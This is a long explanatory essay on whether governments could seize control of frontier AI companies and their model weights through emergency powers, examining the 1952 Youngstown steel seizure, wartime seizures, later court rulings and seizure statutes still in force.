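# Whether governments would gain control of frontier AI anyway through emergency powers

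## The argument that governments already hold the power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments want these models for military and economic use and want to keep them from rivals. Several writers on AI policy have proposed that governments help the companies protect their models from theft by hostile states. Others worry that a government that protects a model will end up controlling it. A common reply is that a state can already take control of a company on its territory through emergency powers, export controls or outright seizure, so a company that accepts its protection gives up little control that it could otherwise have kept.

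The weights, the numbers learned in training, are the part of a model most worth stealing. Developers spend heavily on computing power, data and research to produce them, but anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, point out that a thief may be able to use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Once the weights are stolen, nobody can undo the theft. In one of their scenarios, an American developer withholds a powerful model because it lacks adequate safeguards. A foreign state steals the model, probably with an insider's help, and uses it to build stronger ones.

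The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible for a company without government assistance, as Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that a private company probably cannot get good enough security against the full force of Chinese espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Even if only RAND's more cautious finding is right, a company worried about theft has reason to want help that only a state can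 give.

A security partnership is an arrangement in which a government gives that help. It may be limited to advice and staff vetting, or it may go much further. Aschenbrenner expects constant monitoring of researchers, work inside secure government-style facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and state protection of the data centers. In the most extreme form, the government has physical custody, which means it possesses the weights and the machines that run them, holds the keys, and decides who may enter.

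The case for thinking that even a deep partnership gives away little runs as follows:

1. The state already has compulsory powers over AI companies on its territory, and its legislature can create more.
2. If frontier AI came to matter enough to national security, officials would use those powers.
3. The government would then gain control of the leading models whether or not their developers had accepted its protection.
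4. A security partnership therefore adds little to the control that the government would have had anyway.

### Who makes the argument

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), by Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, contains one of the clearest statements of the argument's premises. In his view, laws on the export of military technology are already broad enough for a government to threaten AI companies with legal action, and governments readily write new laws in a crisis. He imagines that, before any outright nationalization, a couple of officials would visit each lab, politely ask to follow its progress, and mention how messy it would be if Congress or the president had to get involved.

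The legal part of this argument is weakly supported. Herd describes himself as far from expert in law, and he got his list of usable statutes by asking two chatbots, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5. Claude's answer also included the large proviso that authorities and courts would first have to believe that AGI was as dangerous as a weapon. But Herd relies at least as much on a claim that doesn't depend on any statute. Legal systems look solid in peacetime, he writes, but in a perceived crisis "it looks to me like government does what it wants." He had made the same point in an earlier short post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, stressing that governments hold a monopoly on force and will change or ignore laws when a matter seems urgent. In 2026, in a comment on *Tom Smith's Shortform*, he wrote that the answer to his original question now looked like "simply yes".

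Statutes and court rulings can settle whether existing law gives governments enough power to take control of frontier AI. Testing the claim that law will not matter requires looking at what governments did when courts ruled against them, and some of that evidence counts against Herd. In 1952, President Truman returned the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War after the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure.

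*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard, takes the position furthest. It followed the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, when officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In jhallard's view, what the DPA permits today matters less than the fact that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law. The essay openly treats this as a working assumption and leaves the legal questions to others, so it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

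Aschenbrenner, whose forecast is the best known, expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks the result will probably resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than a nationalized industry. His evidence consists of two analogies, the sudden American response to Covid in March 2020 and the Manhattan Project.

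Aschenbrenner's forecast supports the argument less than it seems to. He believes that the need for security is enough by itself to bring the government in, and that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs may well be the trigger. If he is right, protecting the labs is one of the main routes for the state to gain control. A company that refused the protection, or secured its weights another way, would partly close that route, and the forecast gives no basis for estimating how much control the government would gain through the others.

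Wasil and colleagues think the United States would probably nationalize AI development if a model began to improve itself dangerously fast. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues more generally that a government starts with far more hard power than any company, can monitor the company, and can step in by force once it sees the company becoming extremely powerful.

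### Four kinds of control

"Control" covers several different powers, and the argument can hold for one and fail for another.

| Kind of control | What the government can do | What it needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Make the company withhold or withdraw a model | Obedience to a ban |
| Power to command use | Make the company supply an existing model on the government's terms | A finished product, and staff to keep it running |
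| Power to compel changes | Make the company retrain or rebuild a model to order | Skilled work, done in good faith |
| Operating control | Run, copy and develop the model without the company's consent | The weights and enough know-how to use them; after that, nothing |

Much of jhallard's essay describes an imagined dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which shows how different the power to command the use of a model is from the power to compel a company to make a new one. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, but within a quarter the model has fallen behind the best on the market. The government asks for the newest model and gets it, but this one refuses requests that look like automated killing or domestic surveillance. Because the refusals come from the model's training, changing the contract can't remove them. The government demands a retrained version.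 The company replies that the state cannot compel it to make a product that does not exist, and that officials could not specify such a product in technical terms. In the story the government wins this fight too, though winning has downsides. Until then, its power to command use has only given it a model that won't do what it wants.

The argument is most plausible for the power to stop. A ban doesn't require anyone to do skilled work, and a company with its offices, bank accounts and data centers in one country can hardly keep selling a model against that country's orders. Operating control is much harder to gain by decree. It also doesn't by itself include the power to stop, because weights can exist in many copies, and a government that obtained one copy could run the model while the company kept running its own. To have both powers, the government would also need to be able to shut the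 company out of its machines, an ability that physical custody includes.

### Added control and its five conditions

What a company gives away by accepting protection is the added control:

added control = control with the partnership − control without it

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts. It argues that if power would become concentrated anyway, merging the projects adds less concentration than one would think. This added concentration has to be estimated separately for each kind of control, since a partnership might greatly increase operating control without adding to the power to stop.

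The difference can be close to zero for a dull reason, namely that a partnership limited to advice and background checks gives the government hardly any control in the first place. Where the partnership would give it a lot, the difference is close to zero only if five things are true:

1. The government has the legal authority to take the control in question.
2. Officials would use that authority.
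3. The company would comply, or the government could overcome its resistance.
4. What the government took would work.
5. It would work in time.

Even if each condition is likely, it can be unlikely that all of them hold. If, for illustration, each of the five has a 90 percent chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. A partnership that made control certain would raise that chance by about 41 percentage points.

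Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most careful statement of the legal authority. She suggests that the DPA, read literally, might let the president monopolize the computing power that frontier training needs, and so ban such training outside a government project without nationalizing any company. She adds that people dispute whether this could be done in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Skeptics of executive power can also point to 2026, when the Pentagon dropped its DPA threat and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of covered government contracts. A legal analysis in Lawfare concluded that the designation went beyond what the statute allows. As the argument's defenders say, Congress can pass a new statute, but the argument then depends on whether and how quickly Congress would act rather than on powers the state already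 has.

Whether officials would use their powers depends partly on politics, which remain unsettled. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places the United States on a path of "soft" nationalization, in which government control grows without full public ownership. It cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the DPA to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order was reversed in January 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and warn that a US national project would risk an authoritarian seizure of power.

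The journalist Spencer Ackerman and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, want opposite things, but each is campaigning over a decision that he evidently thinks is still open. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman proposes using the DPA to take the AI companies from their owners without payment. That goes well beyond requisition, in which a government takes property by compulsion but normally pays compensation. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, support public ownership only if the companies first fail with investors. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer rejects all such proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the large AI companies and the Trump administration's reported talks about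 buying shares. He objects that officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, which he thinks competition does better. He would address the risks of AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

Herd thinks a company would get nowhere by hiding its progress or fighting the government in court. jhallard worries that a government could replace a chief executive but could not make researchers work eighty-hour weeks, and that much of what keeps a lab at the frontier is know-how nobody has written down. In the imagined dispute, the forced retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month, investors become alarmed, and the government ends up guaranteeing the company's debts in return for board seats. By then the company has fallen behind its competitors. This is one insider's thought experiment, but it has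 a real parallel in Meta, which hired star researchers from its rivals at enormous salaries and still had not regained a place among the top labs when the essay appeared.

The same essay contains the best answer to this objection. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and a lab that depends on 15 executives is far easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable scientists, so a patient government could wait for that to happen. The objection may also apply to partnerships, since researchers who would quit rather than work under government orders might also quit a partnership that turned coercive. Lost know-how would then reduce the government's control in both cases, so the difference between them might barely change.

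The argument's defenders discuss time less than its other conditions. In the emergency that Wasil and colleagues describe, the government should halt the dangerous system, secure its weights and assemble its experts within 48 hours. The Manhattan Project started far more slowly, by Aschenbrenner's own account. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the resulting committee gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay, and the full effort began only in December 1941. Herd allows for one exception to his view, a takeoff (the period in which AI outgrows human abilities) so fast that a company escapes control before the state reacts. But slow enforcement would hurt the government even without a takeoff. If a model loses its lead within a quarter, as jhallard estimates, it would be outdated by the time a government won the right to it after a year in court.

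### Security help and the risk of a coup

How much control a government would gain beyond what it already has matters a great deal to people who fear what it might do with the models. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group with exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's could seize power even in an established democracy. They add that governments might merge AI projects to protect them from terrorists and rival states, which would remove the competitors who could notice and resist a plot. Heads of state and military leaders might also demand access on national-security grounds, and employees would find it hard to stop them.

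That last point favors the view that governments would get control anyway. But the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose would be pointless if the state could get everything it wanted regardless. They prefer public-private partnerships to nationalization, want contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous projects, and ask for security strong enough to hold against senior insiders. They concede that a powerful leader could strip away many of the safeguards, but they think there are some that neither side can remove alone, such as terms of service built into the technology.

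Forethought's note on a single Western project argues that a government can be heavily involved in AI for security reasons without running it. For instance, it could hire the companies as defense contractors, protect several companies at once, or set very high security standards and leave the companies to meet them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this could not work, though the note acknowledges that it was not written by security experts. If this is right, a company can have much of the protection without handing over its machines, and the kind of partnership matters more than whether there is one.

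Most of the cases that can test the argument are American, because most leading developers are. Davidson and colleagues found that by April 2025 only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI. Other states may well come to treat access to such models as a question of sovereignty, as *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts, but few of them have a comparable company to take over. The American cases are the steel seizure of 1952 and the seizure laws still in force, the Pentagon's threat to use the DPA against Anthropic and its later blacklisting of the company, and the export-control order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's Claude models. The other cases are two emergency takeovers in 2025, of British Steel by the British government and of the chipmaker Nexperia by the Dutch government.

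## The 1952 steel seizure and the Youngstown ruling

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no legal authority for the seizure. Justice Hugo Black (1952) wrote the majority opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and the five justices who sided with him wrote separate opinions. American lawyers still start from this decision when they ask what a president may do in an emergency without Congress. Because the government took the mills and then returned them, the case also gives some idea of how long a government can hold a company's property before a court stops it, and how much control the government has in the meantime.

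### From a wage dispute to a seizure

The steelworkers' contracts expired on December 31, 1951. Truman had already referred their dispute with the companies to the Wage Stabilization Board, which supervised pay under wartime controls, and the union kept its members at work while the board studied it. In March the board recommended a package that Time's *Deadlock in Steel* put at 26.1 cents, along with a union shop, which requires every worker to join the union. The union accepted the recommendations, but the companies rejected them. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* reports that the industry had asked for steep price increases, ostensibly to cover its new labor costs, and that talks stalled when federal price officials cut the request back.

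The union called a strike for one minute past midnight on April 9. Truman believed that granting the price increase would wreck his inflation controls and a shutdown would endanger the troops. At 10:30 p.m. on April 8, he told the country in a broadcast that it had no stockpile of the kinds of steel it needed for defense, according to the Truman Library's transcript. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett later swore that 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steels was going into military goods. The companies did not dispute the government's evidence about the emergency.

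### Who ran the mills

Sawyer made the president of each steel company the manager of its mills on behalf of the United States. A press photograph at the Truman Library shows him signing the orders to 74 companies. Truman's Executive Order 10340 left the existing managements in charge unless Sawyer decided otherwise, so no official needed to know how to make steel. The managements went on collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and they could still pay dividends.

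Most importantly, Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions. Time reported that after another round of failed talks he had reluctantly decided to give the union at least part of the board's package, but he never did. When the Supreme Court took the case on May 3, it barred him from changing the terms of employment while the case was pending unless the companies and the union agreed.

In the terms used for AI, Truman had gained the power to command use, since the mills kept supplying the steel he wanted, but not operating control, because the mills still depended on the companies' managers and workers. That dependence became obvious at the end of April, when steelworkers walked out after a district judge ruled against the seizure. In a May 2 telegram to the union's president, held by the Truman Library, Truman asked the union's members to restore the plants to full operation.

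### Fifty-five days

The companies were in court the day after the seizure. The dates below come mostly from the opinions and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952).

| Date in 1952 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 8 | Truman signs the order and Sawyer takes possession |
| April 9 | A district judge hears the companies and refuses to restore the mills at once |
| April 30 | A second district judge, David Pine, orders an end to the seizure; the appeals court suspends his order the same day |
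| May 3 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| May 12–13 | Lawyers argue the case |
| June 2 | The Court rules; Truman gives up the mills; the union strikes |
| June 10 | Truman asks Congress for a seizure law and the Senate refuses |
| July 24 | Six major companies and the union reach agreement |

The government held the mills for 55 days. A judge ordered their return after 22 days, but the appeals court suspended that order, so the owners did not get the mills back until the Supreme Court ruled. This was very fast for litigation. The Supreme Court agreed to take the case one day after receiving the petition, without waiting for the appeals court to decide it.

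Truman ordered the mills returned immediately after the ruling, according to the Truman Library's transcript of his June 10 speech to Congress. Most of the industry shut down on the day of the ruling. The feared emergency was real, though perhaps less extensive than the government's sworn statements had suggested. The companies and the union promised to cooperate on steel for the troops in combat, which Truman thought would cover the most critical military needs but not the rest of the defense program.

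Truman asked Congress for a law allowing the government to run the mills until the parties settled. The Senate rejected his proposal 47 to 32, rejected two other seizure proposals, and then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act, the 1947 labor law that allowed courts to delay a strike for up to 80 days. Truman considered that unfair to workers who had already postponed their strike for 99 days, and he did not use the act. The strike lasted until late July, when Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Settlement of the Steel Strike* (1952) that the two sides had agreed on the basic issues.

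Truman's compliance with the ruling counts against Seth Herd's view that a government does what it wants in a perceived crisis. The Senate's refusal in June 1952 to pass the seizure law Truman wanted weakens the reply that a sufficiently motivated government can always write a new statute.

But Truman's obedience does not guarantee that another president would obey. Truman had told Congress from the beginning that he would accept its decision, which made it easier to accept the Court's. In his opinion, Justice Robert Jackson cited Abraham Lincoln as a contrasting example. During the Civil War, Lincoln claimed the power to suspend habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention, and kept using it despite a judicial challenge until Congress ratified his actions. The Senate might also have voted differently if the dispute had been about a foreign threat inside the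 industry. Many members of Congress had strong views on strikes, and Truman was asking them to choose his remedy over the one in their own labor law.

### The majority's reasons

Black reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order had to come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government admitted that it was not relying on a statute and instead cited the president's position as commander in chief, his general executive power, and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Black answered that military command did not include taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He also concluded that Truman had legislated instead of executing the laws, because the order carried out Truman's own policy and not one set by Congress. Black added that Congress could have authorized the same taking.

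Government lawyers also argued that no judge needed to halt the seizure, since the companies could claim money later if it turned out to be unlawful. Black replied that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful taking, and that the harm from government operation of a going business would be hard to measure. If he had accepted the government's argument, the companies might have won their case and still waited months for the return of the mills.

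Justice Felix Frankfurter based his vote on how Congress had handled seizure powers in the past. Since 1916 Congress had passed at least 16 laws allowing the government to seize factories, railroads or other facilities, and had limited the power each time, for instance to wartime or to a fixed period. In 1947, while Congress was writing the Taft-Hartley Act, the House of Representatives rejected, by more than three to one, a proposal to let the president seize plants to prevent dangerous shutdowns. Senator Robert Taft explained that Congress could pass an emergency law if a particular strike required one. Frankfurter concluded that Congress had withheld the power as clearly as if it had written the refusal into the Act.

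Justice Frankfurter declined to decide what powers Truman would have had if Congress had never legislated on the subject, or if the seizure had been short, explicitly temporary, and set to end automatically unless Congress approved it.

Later courts have made the most use of Jackson's opinion. He thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he distinguished three situations:

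1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. Jackson expected events to settle such cases more than legal theory would.
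3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He then has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the same matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last of these groups. He wrote that Congress had already set procedures for seizing private property in several kinds of emergency, and that Truman had used none of them.

The scope of the ruling depends on how one counts the votes. Only Black and Justice William Douglas reasoned as though Truman would have lost even if Congress had been silent instead of refusing. Justice Harold Burton stressed that Congress had prescribed other procedures, and noted that the country did not face an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Tom Clark agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion. He believed that the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave national emergency,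 but voted against Truman because Congress had set out methods for meeting this particular emergency and Truman had not followed them. Clark and the three dissenters made four of the nine justices who accepted that a president could sometimes take such action on his own authority.

### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in a dissent joined by two other justices, argued that the majority had overlooked the facts. Congress had ordered a huge military buildup and controls on prices. In Vinson's view, a strike would have ruined the buildup, and averting it by letting the companies raise prices would have ruined the price controls. By taking the mills temporarily, Truman had kept both programs going until Congress could decide what to do. Vinson called this executing the laws, and complained that the majority had reduced the president to a "messenger-boy" who could only ask Congress for help.

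Truman had precedents to cite. Lincoln had seized railroads and telegraph lines without a statute, and Congress had later confirmed his power to do so. Franklin Roosevelt had seized a North American Aviation plant during a strike in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War. Jackson, then attorney general, had publicly defended that seizure.

Jackson replied that his earlier work as an advocate did not bind him as a judge, and that the cases were also different. North American was under contract to supply the government, and its owners had virtually consented to the takeover. The strikers were also keeping workers from government-owned machinery and materials, whereas no government property was at stake in the steel mills. Frankfurter found only three seizures before 1952 that resembled Truman's, all between June and December 1941, and thought them too few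 to establish a custom.

The dissent is strongest on speed. The majority assumed that Congress would act if the need was great enough, but Congress did not act even though the strike lasted more than seven weeks. The dissent is weaker on Truman's alternatives, because he could have used existing seizure statutes.

### The statutes Truman did not use

The Selective Service Act of 1948 was the more promising statute. Section 18 let the president place a compulsory order with any plant able to make goods that Congress had authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission. If the producer refused or failed to deliver in time, the president could take immediate possession of the plant and run it. The equivalent laws of 1916 and 1940 had covered only producers who refused. Under the 1948 act, a company that wanted to fill its orders but had lost its workers to a strike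 could still be said to have failed.

One difficulty with using Section 18 was that much of the steel went first to the manufacturers of tanks, planes and ammunition. Clark suggested that the government could have ordered the steel itself and told the mills to ship it straight to those manufacturers. It didn't need to order a mill's entire output to gain the right to seize the mill. But Youngstown Sheet and Tube said in its complaint that it had received no order under Section 18, and Clark noted that the government had never explained why it had not used the law. The reason may be that Section 18 allowed the government to run a seized plant only for its own needs, while Truman wanted steel for the whole economy.

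The other statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, at the time let the president requisition equipment and supplies, and take land and buildings through condemnation. Condemnation is the ordinary court procedure a government uses to buy property from an unwilling owner. The government's lawyers told the Court that this was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

That remark is hard to reconcile with some later accounts of the case. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025) calls the steel seizure the DPA's most famous use and describes the ruling as a limit on the power Truman claimed under the Act. But Truman's order did not mention the DPA, and his lawyers disclaimed its seizure provisions in court. Ward heads a Pentagon division that deals with the defense industry, so the mistake has reached people who would use the Act.

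Frankfurter rejected the argument that the DPA had restored the power Congress refused to grant in 1947, because the part of the Act on labor disputes provided only for voluntary settlement. Clark read the Act as allowing seizure of real property only through ordinary condemnation. Their opinions support Ward's narrower conclusion that a president cannot use the DPA to end a strike by seizing steel mills. But they do not limit the priorities and allocations powers in the Act's first title, which let the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. An AI company could not accurately cite *Youngstown* as a ruling against broad use of those powers, because the Court did not decide that question.

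### Wartime seizures and Montgomery Ward

Most earlier plant seizures were backed by a statute or a declared war, and some happened very quickly. In September 1918 the War Department served a compulsory order on a stamping company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. It took over the Smith & Wesson gun factory about a week after issuing an order that the company did not fill. Clark cited both cases to show that Truman could have used Section 18 in time. They also suggest that a president with a suitable statute may be able to seize a plant at least as quickly as Truman did without one.

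The best-known seizure of the Second World War was of Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company. In April 1944 the company refused to obey the War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, over the union at its Chicago properties, and Roosevelt ordered a seizure. The seizure rested on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which allowed him to take plants, mines and facilities equipped for manufacturing, production or mining. It was doubtful whether a retailer qualified.

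Sewell Avery, the company's chairman, refused to cooperate or leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out of the building. The troops could remove Avery and secure the premises, but the stores still needed their regular staff to sell anything. The government returned the Chicago properties in May, after the employees voted on who should represent them. No court had yet decided whether the seizure was lawful.

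The company kept defying the board, and in December 1944 Roosevelt sent the Army to take over its properties in several cities. The next month a federal district judge ruled that the president had no power to do this, but let the Army stay while the government appealed. In June 1945 an appeals court reversed that ruling and upheld the seizure under the 1943 law. The Army left in October, after the war had ended, and the Supreme Court then set aside the appeals ruling as moot. The government had held the properties for nearly ten months on a disputed reading of a statute, and no final judgment ever settled whether the seizure was legal.

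The justices disagreed in 1952 about what the Montgomery Ward seizure showed. Vinson stressed that Attorney General Francis Biddle had claimed a constitutional power to seize the company whether or not the 1943 law applied. Frankfurter replied that Biddle's formal opinion to Roosevelt, like the appeals court's decision, rested on the statute. If Frankfurter was right, Montgomery Ward mainly helps a president who has at least a doubtful statutory claim. Such a claim was enough to keep the Army in place during the appeal, whereas Truman, with no statute, lost the mills in less than two months.

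### How later courts have used Jackson's categories

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) did the most to loosen *Youngstown*'s limits on presidential power. It arose from the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. President Jimmy Carter had frozen Iranian assets in the United States under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, claimed more than $3 million from Iran's atomic energy organization and had obtained court orders holding Iranian property as security. Under the agreement, Carter and then Ronald Reagan canceled such orders, had the assets transferred, and suspended claims like the company's so that an international tribunal could hear them.

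Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952, wrote the Court's opinion. He found that the 1977 law authorized the president to cancel the orders and move the assets, so these steps had the strong presumption of validity that Jackson gave to acts approved by Congress. The Court also upheld the suspension of claims, although no statute specifically allowed it, because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, Congress had repeatedly accepted the practice, and related laws gave the president wide discretion. Rehnquist wrote that real cases lie along a spectrum from explicit permission to explicit prohibition and do not always fit one of Jackson's three groups.

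This lets a president's lawyers argue from laws that come close to granting the power they need. But Rehnquist emphasized that he meant the opinion to be narrow. The company could still pursue its claim before the tribunal, and the government had not taken over or run an American business.

Courts have also used the categories against presidents. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), more than four years after George W. Bush created military commissions for terrorism suspects, the Supreme Court ruled that they broke limits set by Congress. Congress responded within four months with a law authorizing new commissions. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that Bush could not order Texas to comply with an international court's judgment because the relevant treaty did not by itself have the force of domestic law. A president acting against Congress did win in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), but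 that case was about recognizing foreign governments, a power the Court considered the president's alone.

*Hamdan* is stronger evidence than the steel case that governments get the powers they want. The president lost in court, went to Congress, and obtained a statute before the end of the year. The two cases suggest that a defeat in court gives a president a reason to seek legislation, and that whether he gets it depends on the politics of the dispute.

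### The ruling applied to an AI company

If a president ordered officials to take over a frontier AI company without statutory authority, the company would cite *Youngstown*. It would have a strong case, but it might not win. Frankfurter gave weight to Congress's refusal to authorize seizures, but that refusal concerned strikes. Government lawyers would argue that seizing a company to stop a dangerous model, or to keep its weights from Chinese spies, was a response to a foreign threat, and they could rely on *Dames & Moore*. They could also cite Clark's view of grave emergencies. The company's better argument would be Jackson's, that Congress has regulated the seizure of private property and a president may not ignore its conditions. The strength of that argument now depends on which seizure laws are still in force.

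If a statute did authorize the seizure, *Youngstown* would strengthen the president's case. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would be supported by the strongest of presumptions, and that the burden of persuasion would rest heavily on anyone who challenged it. The company could still argue that the statute did not cover it, as Montgomery Ward did, and could demand compensation, but it might have to do so with officials already on its premises.

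Delay in reversing a seizure matters more for models than for steel mills. Truman could return the mills in a day, and the owners then had everything back except the steel sold in the meantime. Weights are easy to copy, so a government that had held them for 55 days could return the originals and keep a copy. A judge could order officials to delete it, but the company would have trouble checking that they had. Even if they obeyed, the government might have held the model long enough for it to be useful, since jhallard estimates that a model loses its lead within about three months, and 55 days is more than half of that.

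Frankfurter left open whether a president could lawfully order a brief seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. Such a seizure would have been of limited use to Truman, who needed steel for as long as the dispute lasted. But a government that wanted a copy of a model might need only a few days. This is the mildest form of seizure and the one whose legality the 1952 decision leaves least certain, and it could be enough to give the government lasting operating control.

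An order alone, however, would not give officials a copy of the weights. Sawyer took possession of the mills by signing documents because the companies obeyed under protest and their own people kept the furnaces running. An AI company might likewise obey and hand over its weights, or it might ask a judge for an emergency order while its staff held on to the keys. The steel companies' request for such an order failed on the first day, so an AI company would probably have to resist without a court order protecting it. A government with physical custody of the weights would not depend on what the staff chose to do.

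A security partnership could also improve the government's position in court. Jackson distinguished the North American Aviation seizure partly by citing the owners' near consent and the government property inside the plant. A partnership that placed government-owned machines in an AI company's data centers, with the company's agreement, would create similar facts. They would not make a later takeover lawful by themselves, and a careful contract could limit the company's consent to protection. But the company would find it harder to argue, as the steel owners did, that the state had entered purely private property uninvited.

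## Seizure laws still in force and the 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs

After *Youngstown*, a president who wants to seize a company needs a statute, or at least a plausible claim to one. The DPA once provided one in Title II, its requisition power, but Congress let that title lapse on June 30, 1953, as the defense analyst Nicastro told a House subcommittee in *Mission Critical* (2024). Congress formally repealed it in 2009, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026). Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the DPA therefore relies on a power the Act no longer contains.

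Title III, which lets the president finance defense production, is a poor substitute for Title II. The Pentagon has bought stakes in several private companies since mid-2025, including 15 percent of the mining firm MP Materials for $400 million. It might cite Title III as one legal basis for these purchases. Press argues that Title III doesn't authorize them, because Congress would have had little reason to write Title II if Title III had always let the government acquire interests in companies.

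The Pentagon bought its stakes in companies through voluntary deals, so the purchases would be weak precedent for a forced takeover even if they were lawful. But the White House had asked Congress for clear authority to buy such stakes, and the Pentagon bought them without it. The companies wanted the money and had no reason to sue. An AI company in a friendly security partnership might similarly let officials go beyond their clear legal powers.

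### The statutes that still allow seizure

Three older laws still let a president take over private facilities.

| Law | Trigger | What the government may take | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 (now 50 U.S.C. § 3816) | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order; no war or declared emergency is necessary | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company | Fair rental |
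| Title 10 (now 10 U.S.C. § 4882, formerly § 2538) | War or imminent war, and a company's refusal of an order | Plants that can make arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies | Fair rental |
| Communications Act, section 706 (47 U.S.C. § 606) | For radio, war, a threat of war, or another national emergency; for wire, war or a threat of war | Use or control of radio stations, some devices, and facilities for wire communication | Just compensation, which Congress must appropriate |

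The Selective Service Act is still the most promising seizure law, as it was for Truman. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, allows seizure if a company delivers late or supplies the wrong "kind or quality" of goods. A company that delivered a model trained to refuse military tasks might therefore have failed to fill its order.

Since 1973, an order worth more than $25 million has required written notice to two congressional committees and a wait of 60 days in session, during which either house could block it. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot veto executive action, so the veto is probably void, though the waiting period may survive. Officials in a hurry could place a smaller order, because the government can seize a plant if the company defaults, whatever the order's size. A smaller order would work better for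 a few months' access to a model than for a copy of its weights, which would cost far more than $25 million.

The bigger problem for the government is that the law covers only "articles or materials". Officials could argue that a file of weights is an article, since a company can put it on a disk and deliver it. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan, a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things and not electronic data. Access to a model over the internet looks even less like an article. When Congress wrote the DPA two years after the Selective Service Act, it named services separately from materials. The Selective Service Act also covers only goods bought exclusively for military or atomic-energy use, which would rule out a model that the president wanted for the whole government.

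A data center fits the phrase "other facility" fairly well, but the president may take only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that failed to comply with the order. Anthropic runs much of its work on Amazon's and Google's computers, so its refusal would not clearly entitle the government to take those companies' data centers. The government could also send orders to Amazon and Google, but they might not be able to unlock a customer's weights.

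The Title 10 power, set out in the U.S. Code under *Industrial mobilization*, has no waiting period. It lets the president order "products or materials", but it allows seizure only of plants that can manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". A model that plans military operations might count as a necessary supply, though training one is hard to describe as manufacturing. The company must also have refused the order, so one that tried and failed to fill it could not be seized under this power.

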